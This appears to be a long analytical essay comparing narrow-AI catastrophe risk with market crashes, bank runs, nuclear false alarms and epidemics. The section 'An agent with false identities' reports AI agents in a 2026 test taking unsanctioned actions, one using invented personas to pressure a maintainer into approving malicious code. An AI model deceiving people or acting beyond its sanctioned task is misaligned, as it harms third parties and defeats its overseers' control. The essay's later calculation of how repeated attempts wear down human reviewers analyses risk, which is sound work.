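The high-frequency programs behaved as usual during the crash but couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, which is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. The 16 accounts it classifies as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the second-by-second relationship between their trading and the price didn't change during the crash.

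How much blame the fund deserves is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention an argument by Nanex, a market-data firm, that the fund never placed orders demanding an immediate sale, and a later study that found about half of its orders did. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. If his orders contributed much to the crash, misuse was one of its causes.

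### Two false headlines

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell about 1% between 1:08 and 1:10 and had rebounded by 1:13 (Silverstein, 2013, *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking*). The companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*.

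At 1:12, about two minutes after prices had stopped falling, the Associated Press (2013) stated that the post was false. Some traders may have noticed that no other reporter at the White House had heard an explosion, and others may have liked the lower prices. Daily Maverick reports that some traders attributed the fall and the rebound to automated trading. That is plausible, because programs can act on a headline faster than people can read it, but traders' impressions don't show how much of the movement the programs caused.

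A false headline in 2025 moved far more money without a hack. Share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. On the morning of 7 April, a Fox News interviewer asked Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider pausing them for 90 days, and Hassett replied that Trump would decide. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) traces the headline to that answer. At about 10:11 an X account with some 1,100 followers announced that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. Dozens of other accounts repeated it, as did one with more than 850,000 followers.

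At about 10:15 an anchor on the business channel CNBC read the claim aloud and said the channel would try to find its source. An employee who wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed the claim then put it on the screen, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Reuters published the claim at 10:20 and credited CNBC.

A trader who checked the story at that point would have found it on X, on television and from a news agency, and would have seen the market rising, but all of this came from one mistake. The rumour was moving prices, and CNBC was covering it because prices were moving. This was an information cascade, in which each participant could truthfully cite someone else as the source.

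Roberts (2025) reported that day, in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause sends markets*, that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain. CNBC broadcast the White House's denial at 10:33, according to PolitiFact. The correction took longer than in 2013, probably because only the White House could say what the president was considering, whereas anybody near the White House in 2013 could tell that it hadn't exploded.

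It's hard to know what ranking programs contributed. X's paid badges increase a post's reach, and many of the accounts that spread the claim had one. However, the usual estimate of the swing, $2.4 trillion, is measured from 10:08, three minutes before the earliest post that reporters found, and the owner of the small account claimed to have heard the news from trading desks. The rumour may therefore have reached some traders before it reached X. It was also plausible. Two days later, Trump paused most of the tariffs for 90 days, though not those on China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%.

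### Why it can make sense to join a bank run

False headlines do little lasting damage to share prices because the shares are worth roughly as much once the report is corrected as they were before it. But a false report about a bank can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail before the report is corrected.

Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1 million each and has lent all of the money out. The loans will be repaid in full eventually, but would fetch only $80 million in a hurried sale. A depositor who stays earns $10,000 in interest if nothing happens. In a run, the first 80 people in the queue get their money and the rest get nothing, so joining the queue gives an 80% chance of being paid and staying at home gives none. If *q* is the chance of a run, then on average

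staying pays (1 − *q*) × $1.01 million

withdrawing pays (1 − *q*) × $1 million + *q* × $0.8 million

Withdrawing is better once *q* is above about 1.2%. A depositor can be quite sure that the bank is sound, and 98% sure that everyone else will stay calm, and still do better by withdrawing. When everybody reasons like this, the run happens. A rumour can therefore cause a run by making depositors slightly less sure that others will stay calm, even if it convinces nobody that the bank is unsound.

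### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was in a weaker position than this imaginary bank, because it really had lost money on long-term bonds, which fell in value as interest rates rose. Most of its customers were technology companies with far more in their accounts than the $250,000 that American deposit insurance covers, and many of their founders and investors knew one another. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) calls this the largest bank run in history.

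Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, said in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that on the morning of the run SVB had only about $5 billion in collateral set aside for emergency loans from the central bank, against more than $150 billion of uninsured deposits. It borrowed against the collateral around midday, and the money was gone within hours. By the following morning it expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion, according to Barr's remarks in Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank’s Deposits in Final Days*. Regulators closed the bank before those withdrawals could happen.

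*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) tested whether social media contributed to the run by comparing banks that people had discussed a lot on Twitter before the crisis with banks they had discussed less. In the 2025 revision, the shares of the much-discussed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their value during the run. These banks also lost more deposits that quarter if they already had the usual weaknesses, such as many uninsured customers. A June 2023 draft had put the difference in share prices at 6.6 points and found that negative posts did extra damage, but the revision found no such effect of negativity. The amount of attention a bank got, especially through widely shared posts, predicted its losses.

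That fits how runs work, since a neutral post that everybody sees can still make people wonder what others will do. The evidence that Twitter caused the losses is weaker. Banks discussed on Twitter may have customers who would have run anyway after a few phone calls. The deposit figures were also only quarterly, so most of the results concern share prices. Cookson and colleagues found that posts naming SVB's stock symbol came before posts about the bank in general, which suggests that depositors picked up the alarm from investors. None of this isolates the effect of Twitter's ranking program.

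SVB wasn't the only bank in trouble. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks to identify 22 runs that month, about ten times the number of banks that failed. A fairly small number of large depositors drove the runs. Most of the banks survived by borrowing, including from the Federal Reserve.

On Sunday 12 March the government promised to protect all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks new emergency loans. Large outflows from other banks continued on Monday and stopped on Tuesday, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve. The timing suggests that the rescue worked after a day, but First Republic Bank still failed in May. SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, by the first official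 estimate.

Warnings about Silicon Valley Bank were largely true, so better information wouldn't have saved it. Fact-checking can stop people from acting on a false headline, but it doesn't help when each depositor is right to withdraw because the others are withdrawing.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Three weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were unusually bad.

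Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He had learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles rather than five, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and radar on the ground showed nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even, and he only felt sure it was false some 23 minutes afterwards, when no missiles had arrived. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of a launch.

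Petrov didn't control any missiles, and accounts in which he saved the world by himself are probably exaggerated. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no leader would have ordered an attack on the evidence of a single system, without confirmation from radar and other sources. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so. But even if the claim is true, had Petrov reported that the warning was real, his superiors would have had only minutes to contradict him.

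This alarm came from a computer that had one job and did it badly that night. The computer did not have to be intelligent or persuasive, because it had the authority of a warning system. In 1983, a man who had trained as an engineer and knew how such systems fail stood between the alarm and the decision. The war games with language models had no one between the model's advice and the decision.

### A minister and a fake news story

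In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The article named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the job in May. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter on 23 December that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered the next day that the story was entirely fictitious, and Asif later wrote that Pakistan's weapons were only a deterrent.

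Neither country seems to have moved any forces. They are thousands of kilometres apart and had no dispute at the time that would have made an attack likely, so the exchange was more embarrassing than dangerous. It is still good evidence for the narrow claim that a senior minister in a nuclear-armed state can take a crude fake seriously and answer it in public before anybody has checked it. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and the same story about an Indian minister might have been much harder to dismiss if both armies had been on alert that week. No AI is known to have helped write the fake story.

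### An agent with false identities

The most recent case is the only one in which an AI system chose to deceive people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a computer-security exercise. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of its 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

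In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it did so while trying to complete its task, which makes this a rare documented case of the autonomous route to harm. AISI warns against reading too much into the incident because the conditions were unusual and the agent may have believed at times that it was in a fictional test. Mythos 5 is also a highly capable general-purpose model, so the incident is weak evidence about narrow systems. It is relevant to the claim mainly because of how it ended. The agent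 used fake supporters, a very small synthetic consensus, to try to influence one person's decision, and that person wasn't impressed.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | What amplified it | How long it lasted | Loss | What stopped it | Part played by automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | One fund's $4.1 billion sale | Fast reselling, then firms withdrawing | About 35 minutes | A fall of 5–6%, mostly recovered | Five-second halt, returning buyers | Central, but simple programs |
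| False AP post, 2013 | Hacked account | AP's reputation | About 5 minutes | $136.5 billion, recovered | Traders' doubts, AP's denial | Probably large, not measured |
| False tariff report, 2025 | Misreported interview | X, CNBC, Reuters and rising prices | Under half an hour | A $2.4 trillion swing, mostly reversed | White House denial | Unknown |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Announcement of real losses | Closely connected depositors, Twitter | Two days to failure | One large bank, about $20 billion to the insurance fund | Closure, guarantee, emergency loans | Ranking's part unknown |
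| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | International tension | Under half an hour | None | Petrov's judgement, no radar confirmation | Central: a computer raised the alarm |
| Pakistani minister, 2016 | Invented news story | The minister's public reply | About a day after the reply | None | Israel's denial | None known |
| AISI's agents, 2026 | An agent pursuing its task | Internet access, disabled filters | About three days | No known harm | A maintainer's refusal, security staff | Central: general-purpose models |

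### What the record leaves out

Correction eventually worked in every row of the table, but this is not very reassuring, because a war that ended civilisation would have left nobody to record the failure. Suppose there had been ten nuclear alarms as serious as Petrov's. If each had a 10% chance of starting such a war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 35%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 90%. In both cases, the survivors would look back on ten near misses and ten successful corrections.

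This argument has a limit that people often overlook. A nuclear war could kill a hundred million people and still leave billions of survivors to record it. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore real, though not very strong, evidence about the risk of a global catastrophe. It is only for harm close to extinction that the historical record provides almost no evidence.

Other gaps in the record make institutions look more fragile than they are. Journalists write about the false post that moved trillions of dollars and ignore the thousands that had no effect on markets. The AP hoax is famous partly because it was unusual. A study of share prices after every false claim about the president's health would probably find that the typical effect is zero.

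Secrecy also biases the record of known cases, though it isn't obvious in which direction. The Soviet alarm became public only in the 1990s, through the memoirs of a retired general. Other alarms presumably remain secret. If so, there have been more triggers than we know of, but also more quiet corrections. AISI is now sensibly responding to the same problem by searching its older tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

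### If the triggers come again and again, or all at once

Each safeguard in these cases faced a single disturbance. An AI system that could easily produce false signals could produce many and time several to arrive within the same hour.

Trading halts should work well against repeated false signals, because each halt gives people time to find out that the latest rumour is wrong. After 2010 American regulators added a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced it with limits on how far a price can move. But a halt can't help much if the bad news is real. In March 2020 the pandemic set off the market-wide halt four times in ten days, and prices kept falling between halts. Market-wide halts also apply only to falls, so they would not have stopped the false rally in April 2025.

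Many separate trading halts at once can cause confusion. On 24 August 2015 nearly 1,300 halts hit about 470 American shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares in them weren't trading. China fared worse with a market-wide halt, which it introduced on the first trading day of 2016 and abandoned after four days because investors who feared being locked in had rushed to sell before the limit was reached. Like depositors in a bank run, they expected others to do the same. A halt works best when it is short, it covers everyone, and people aren't afraid of what happens after it.

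Deposit guarantees are sturdier. In the example above, a guaranteed depositor who stays at home during a run still gets $1 million back, so there is never a reason to join the queue, however many rumours spread. Simultaneous runs are a harder test. At the end of 2022 the American insurance fund held about $128 billion against roughly $10 trillion of insured deposits, so it could never pay everyone. People trust it because they expect the government to make up the difference, which a weaker state may be unable to do. Ireland, for example, guaranteed its banks in September 2008 and needed an international rescue two years later.

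A new guarantee also takes time to arrange, and people have to believe it. American officials had a weekend to act in March 2023. A campaign that set off runs at thirty banks on a Monday morning and faked announcements from the regulator would leave officials less time and make their real announcement harder to recognise. Insurance that people already have and understand avoids both problems, which is an argument for settling its terms before a crisis.

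Human doubt is the safeguard that repetition wears down most easily. If a software maintainer turns away malicious code 19 times out of 20, and an agent tries forty maintainers as careful as that one, the chance that at least one of them gives in is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

AISI says that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports similar warnings from security specialists about approvals that depend on a single person. Requiring a second, independent reviewer would cut the chance of success in this example to about 10%. People may also become more suspicious after a few attempts, although a reviewer who starts rejecting everything is no longer useful.

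Simultaneous signals also undermine doubt by making a false alarm more believable. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand and never misses a real attack. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is perhaps one in 100,000, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that night might be one in a hundred, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be true. An officer who rightly doubted the alarm on the quiet night could now reasonably believe it. If a stream of fabricated reports had created the crisis, everyone in the chain could reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion. The share traders of 2010 faced a milder version of this problem when they saw everything falling together and concluded that something terrible must have happened.

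Nuclear rivals have no equivalent of an exchange that can pause trading for everyone for five seconds. Each side has to decide separately whether to wait, and a leader who thinks waiting means losing land-based missiles is in much the same position as a depositor near the back of the queue. Submarine-based missiles reduce that pressure because they would survive a first strike, which gives the leader time to check whether the alarm is real. Their effect is roughly like that of deposit insurance, but it depends on the leader remembering during an alarm that these missiles would survive.

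## Comparison with pathogens

None of those crises came close to ten million deaths. COVID-19 passed that figure within two years, and the virus that causes it has a genome of about 30,000 letters and cannot think or plan. People who think a narrow AI could do as much damage therefore compare it with a virus. The comparison is good evidence that something can be deadly without being intelligent, but it is less clear that this applies to a system that has to act through people's decisions.

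### Getting past the immune system

Critch and Krueger used a comparison with viruses to explain how an AI could be prepotent, meaning unstoppable and as world-changing as humanity, without being generally intelligent. A virus takes cells apart to copy itself, and if it does so fast enough, the whole organism dies as a side effect. The virus only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, which they call "a domain-specific problem", so it doesn't have to be more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense.

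Applying the virus comparison to elections and markets is a natural extension of the original argument, which was about self-copying machines. Courts, recounts, trading halts and sceptical officers would correspond to the immune system, and the AI would only have to get past them.

The example of viruses shows that something with narrow abilities can cause large-scale harm, but not that it's likely to. Of the few hundred kinds of virus known to infect people, only a handful have killed ten million. A narrow problem can also be extremely hard. Viruses inherit their ways of evading the immune system from a long line of successful ancestors, and a program for bringing down governments would have no such inheritance.

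The analogy also depends on what the host represents. In Critch and Krueger's example, the host is a single organism, but humanity is more like a species. Viruses often kill organisms and very rarely wipe out a species. Steinhardt (2022), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, explains that a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of hosts to infect. Pathogens that do wipe out a species tend to have another way to survive, such as a second species that they don't kill or a form that stays infectious for a long time. If each country is an organism, the analogy makes it fairly easy to imagine a narrow AI ruining one country but rather hard to imagine it ruining all of them.

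Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead uses viruses to argue that some technologies leave little room for mistakes. The damage from a bridge collapse stays in one place, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads and becomes harder to contain. Engineers made bridges and planes safe partly by learning from failures, which isn't an option with something that could kill nearly everyone the first time it fails. He says a building that stored such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, although a bridge needn't.

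The AI Carlsmith describes is far from narrow. It makes plans, understands how gaining power would help it, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as strategy or persuasion. A feed-ranking program that goes wrong, by contrast, doesn't copy itself onto new machines or stop its owner from switching it off. It falls somewhere between the bridge and the virus, because the posts it promotes can spread even though the program itself doesn't.

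Steinhardt asked more generally what past catastrophes had in common. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, all of them epidemics, wars or famines. He concluded that a cause of global harm either starts at a global scale, as a change in climate does, or has a way to reach that scale, as pathogens do by copying themselves and armies do by coordinating.

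A narrow AI might satisfy this condition in more than one way. A company can install the same ranking program on billions of phones in a single update, and people then copy the posts it promotes. This goes beyond Steinhardt's argument. He thinks AI resembles the historical killers because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate in larger groups than people can, which fits large groups of capable agents better than it fits a feed. He also gives a reason for doubt, which is that people have invented many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe of that size.

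Ten million deaths is a much lower threshold, about 0.12% of the people alive today. In Steinhardt's data, sudden events that killed 0.1% of humanity happened slightly less than once a decade, though the period since about 1960 has been unusually calm. The worst epidemics struck populations already weakened by famine, as one would expect if fragility matters as much as the trigger, although hunger is only loosely comparable to distrust among voters.

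### How far a disease spreads

The simplest model of an epidemic divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. If S and I are the shares of the population who are susceptible and infected, then at any moment

rate of new infections = β × S × I

rate of recoveries = γ × I

where β measures how easily the infection passes between people and γ how quickly they recover. The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, is the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. In the standard theory, which *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model* sets out, a single case starts an epidemic only if R₀ is above 1. Below that, each case leads to less than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies away.

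*Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* derives a formula for the share of people, ρ, who have caught the disease by the end:

1 − ρ = e^(−R₀ρ)

The left side is the share of people who escape infection. On the right, R₀ρ is the average number of infectious contacts per person over the whole epidemic, and the expression gives the chance of having none. With an R₀ of 2.5, within the range of early estimates for COVID-19, ρ is about 89%. At the peak, about 23% of the population would be infected at once. The epidemic begins to shrink when 60% have caught the disease, but the people infected at that point keep infecting others, which raises the total to 89%.

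Small changes in R₀ matter most when it is close to 1. At 0.9 there is no epidemic, at 1.1 the disease reaches about 18% of people, and at 1.5 it reaches about 58%. A modest improvement in hygiene can therefore prevent an outbreak in a town where R₀ is just above 1, but hardly help where it is much higher.

The model overestimates the share of people who must be infected to reach herd immunity, because it assumes that everyone mixes at random. *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) models a population in which people differ in age and in how many others they meet. The most sociable people tend to catch the disease first, and their immunity then slows its spread more than the immunity of an average person would. With an R₀ of 2.5, this population reached herd immunity when 43% had been infected, compared with 60% under random mixing.

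### How far a rumour spreads

Rumours fit the same picture with one important change. Patients stop being infectious because they recover, but people often stop telling a story because they find that everyone has heard it. Daley and Kendall built a model around this difference in the 1960s, and Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, extends it to networks of communities. The model divides people into ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, who know the story but no longer pass it on. If S, I and R are their shares of the population, then

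dS/dt = −αSI

dI/dt = αSI − βI(I + R)

Here α measures how readily a spreader turns someone who hasn't heard the story into another spreader, and β measures how readily a spreader stops telling it after meeting someone who already knows it.

In this model every story spreads, however dull, because the first spreaders meet almost nobody who has heard it, so almost nothing discourages them. Ducasse calls this a hair-trigger effect.

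The two models are more alike than they look. If one solves the rumour equations for the share of people who have heard the story by the end, the result is the same formula as for a disease, with 1 + α/β in place of R₀. That number is always above 1. In the basic version α and β are equal, so the rumour travels as far as a disease with an R₀ of 2 and about 20% of people never hear it. (*The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* gives the share as 0.203 for a very large population.)

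A rumour can spread without a threshold only if people have no other reason to stop talking. If they also get bored at a constant rate γ, just as patients recover, the threshold returns and the rumour takes off only if α is greater than γ.

In Ducasse's simulations, an opinion can also end up confined to separate bubbles because people keep quiet when they see that others already know it, an effect with no obvious medical counterpart. This can happen when people look beyond their own community to judge whether the opinion is old news. If they look only at their own community, it spreads through the whole network.

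People may also need to hear a claim more than once before they repeat it. In *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor*, Rada, Coletti and colleagues (2020) analyzed the case where everyone needs to hear it the same number of times.

| Hearings needed | Never hear it | Hear it but never become spreaders | Become spreaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 63% |
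| 3 | 7% | 43% | 50% |

More people hear the rumour when it is harder to believe, but fewer pass it on. It reaches more people because early spreaders keep repeating it until they meet someone who is already convinced. In the model, spreaders never get discouraged, but real ones might give up after a week of failing to convince anyone.

*Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions* (Guilbeault and Centola, 2021) argues that many social phenomena are complex contagions, which are ideas or behaviours that people adopt only after exposure to several others who have them. For example, several friends who each make a claim once may be more convincing than one friend who keeps repeating it. A single contact may be enough for a rumour that people find easy to believe, as *Simplicial models of social contagion* acknowledges. People usually want more confirmation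 before they do something costly or risky, such as joining a strike.

A belief that people adopt only after hearing it from two sources would probably die out where a cold would spread. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a new belief, and everybody has ten friends chosen at random. About 1% of people have at least one friend who holds the belief, but only about 1 in 22,000 have at least two. In real networks, a person's friends tend to know one another, which helps such beliefs spread because a few believers can all be friends with the same person. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* describes a controlled experiment by Centola in which behaviour spread more widely and quickly in clustered networks than in random ones. A virus usually spreads better through random links, because in a tight group it soon runs out of new people to infect.

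In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, researchers used 39 coordinated Twitter bots to spread positive messages among real users and tracked how often each user saw them. The results favoured complex contagion, in which people usually need exposure from several sources before they pass a message on. They also suggest that an operator with enough fake accounts could supply those sources.

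Falsehood doesn't seem to make information more infectious by itself. *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2020) estimated an R₀ for information about COVID-19 on each of five platforms, and found that information from reliable and questionable sources spread in much the same way. But an R₀ estimated from posts is only weak evidence of contagion, because a burst of posts looks the same whether people picked up the topic from one another or all read the same news.

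### One virus and two hundred governments

Nearly every government faced the same virus during the pandemic, so it is the closest thing to a test of how much decisions matter. The results varied enormously, even without interference from an AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a global catastrophe, but reported deaths are a poor guide to its scale. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) point out in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that countries differed in how much they tested and how doctors certified the cause of death. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the difference between all deaths and the number expected without the pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated 14.91 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. That is 9.49 million more than the deaths reported as due to COVID-19, according to *Force majeure impact on citizen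 science*. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* gives a slightly higher total of 15.86 million, with 5.89 million in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021.

According to the same source, Bulgaria had about 521 excess deaths per 100,000 people per year over the two years, and Peru had 413 in 2020. In seven countries and territories, including Japan, Taiwan, Mongolia and New Zealand, fewer people died than expected. At Bulgaria's rate, the world would have had about 80 million excess deaths over the two years, and at Japan's rate it would have had none.

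Governments aren't responsible for all of that difference. Six of the seven places that did best are islands or groups of islands, which can close their borders more easily. Bulgaria has an old population, and many people there were already in poor health. But Japan's population is even older, and Britain, also an island, did much worse than Japan.

Delay is the clearest way that decisions cause deaths. In March 2020, infections in many Western cities were doubling roughly every three days. At that rate, infections double seven times in three weeks, so a government that waits that long faces 128 times as many as at the start.

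COVID-19 would still have killed many people under better governments, and could have killed more under worse ones. If it had infected 89% of the world's population and killed one in 200 of those infected, the toll would have been about 35 million. The actual toll in the first two years was less than half that, partly because people stayed at home and scientists produced vaccines within a year. So the pandemic is evidence of successful correction as well as of failure.

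In 2020, AI safety researchers argued about what the response to COVID-19 implied for AI risk. The pessimists pointed out that governments had previous epidemics to learn from, years of expert warnings and at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, yet most Western countries hadn't stocked up on protective equipment or built up testing. As late as March, people were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu. If institutions couldn't act in time against a danger as familiar as an epidemic, the pessimists saw little reason to expect them to do better with AI.

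Others replied that most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a technology that develops over years. They also thought the pandemic brought new problems, such as worldwide shortages, whereas the causes of AI failures would already be familiar from weaker systems. Developers can also decline to release a dangerous system, while nobody can prevent every new disease. The pessimists answered that the shortages had been easy to foresee, and that officials had mishandled simple problems too, such as by delaying the expansion of testing.

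That argument was about AI that becomes more capable and general over several years. The most comforting reply, that there would be plenty of time to respond, doesn't apply to a narrow system that sets off a crisis in one afternoon. It applies more to feeds, whose effects build up slowly, but governments have had more than a decade to respond to those.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

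A virus copies itself inside people without their consent, while a story normally needs people who choose to repeat it, which gives them a chance to doubt it. Ranking programs partly remove that chance, so the spread they cause resembles infection much more than gossip does. Someone who watches a clip to the end, perhaps in disgust, may cause the program to show it to more people without deciding to share it.

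The analogy is weakest on bodily harm. A virus kills people directly, whereas a false story contributes to deaths only through further decisions, such as attacking a neighbour, refusing a medicine or launching a missile. COVID-19 would have killed people even if every government had behaved perfectly, but a narrow AI that acts only through collective decisions would kill nobody if those decisions were good enough. Bad decisions could still kill very many people where the decision-makers control nuclear weapons.

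Viruses adapt through random copying errors, and a successful variant usually takes weeks or months to become common. A ranking program can learn from yesterday's clicks, and a propagandist can test a hundred versions of a message in a morning. AI clearly adapts faster, but its targets may be better prepared. A new virus can infect people whose immune systems have never encountered anything like it. Steinhardt thinks humans are similarly unadapted to AI, and he may be right about machines that copy themselves. His claim is less convincing for persuasion, because people have long had to deal with lies from one another.

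Immunity to a disease requires no thought and can be provided in advance by a vaccine, whereas resistance to a false story usually depends on knowing relevant facts or trusting a source, and it may not help with the next story. Defences can also do harm. Some people with severe COVID-19 died largely because their immune systems overreacted, and Romania's court arguably overreacted too when it cancelled an election to protect its integrity.

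Slow influence is much harder to detect than an infection, because a laboratory can test a swab for a virus but no test shows whether a voter's opinion came from an online feed. A sudden false signal is often easier to detect than an infection. The 2013 hoax about the White House lasted about five minutes, whereas COVID-19 circulated for weeks before scientists identified it.

Nobody can recall a virus once it has spread, but a company can switch off a ranking program within hours, and most of the persuasion that researchers have measured fades within months. However, nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded. And although a country can rerun an election, some things people do while they believe something false, such as launching a missile strike, can't be undone.

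Steinhardt lists 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Fifteen were epidemics, and none were caused by an AI system. Lies and panic presumably contributed to many of the 33 wars on the list, so bad collective decisions have killed on this scale. But people made those decisions without AI, so the wars show how dangerous such decisions can be but not how much AI would add to the danger.

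### AI that helps people make pathogens

Somebody could also use AI to help make a dangerous pathogen. The disease itself would then cause the deaths, and collective decisions would matter mainly in the response. This differs from causing a catastrophe by manipulating institutions, but it wouldn't require general intelligence either.

Hong and colleagues tested part of this idea in a randomised trial published in 2026. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology tasks. Some could use the chatbots of the time, while the others could use only ordinary internet searches. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial was too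 small to rule out a moderate benefit.

A 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of biosecurity experts had suggested a larger danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. An AI model had already done so by the time the survey appeared. The trial suggests that doing well on a test is quite different from helping a beginner in the laboratory. However, it used models that are now more than a year old, and it didn't include trained biologists, who might get more out of the same advice.

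### Forecasts

Steinhardt estimated from a count of past events that there was about a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. The count is uncertain because older disasters often went unrecorded. His personal judgement was that AI would add another 10 percentage points.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, gave separate estimates. They were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and specialists in particular dangers. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100.

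| Cause | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

Later writers often quote only one of these numbers. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions a roughly 3% chance that AI causes extinction, which is the specialists' estimate and nearly eight times the superforecasters'.

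The superforecasters judged AI about a fifth as likely to cause extinction as to cause catastrophe. For engineered pathogens, the ratio was only about one-eightieth. These ratios are rough because they compare medians, but they suggest that the forecasters expected AI to cause harm differently from a plague. A plague tends to leave survivors, whereas a capable AI with a hostile goal could seek them out. The AI figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk from narrow systems.

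The forecasts also date from 2022, and participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and the specialists about 9%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. The organisers checked the early results and found no clear relationship between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and how worried they were about the long term, so the mistakes don't show which group was right about extinction.

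Saeri and colleagues ran a newer survey in late 2025 that covered only AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Their 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and, assuming that governments and companies took no extra precautions, gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The estimate for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes persuasion and political strategy as well as weapons development, was 21.5%.

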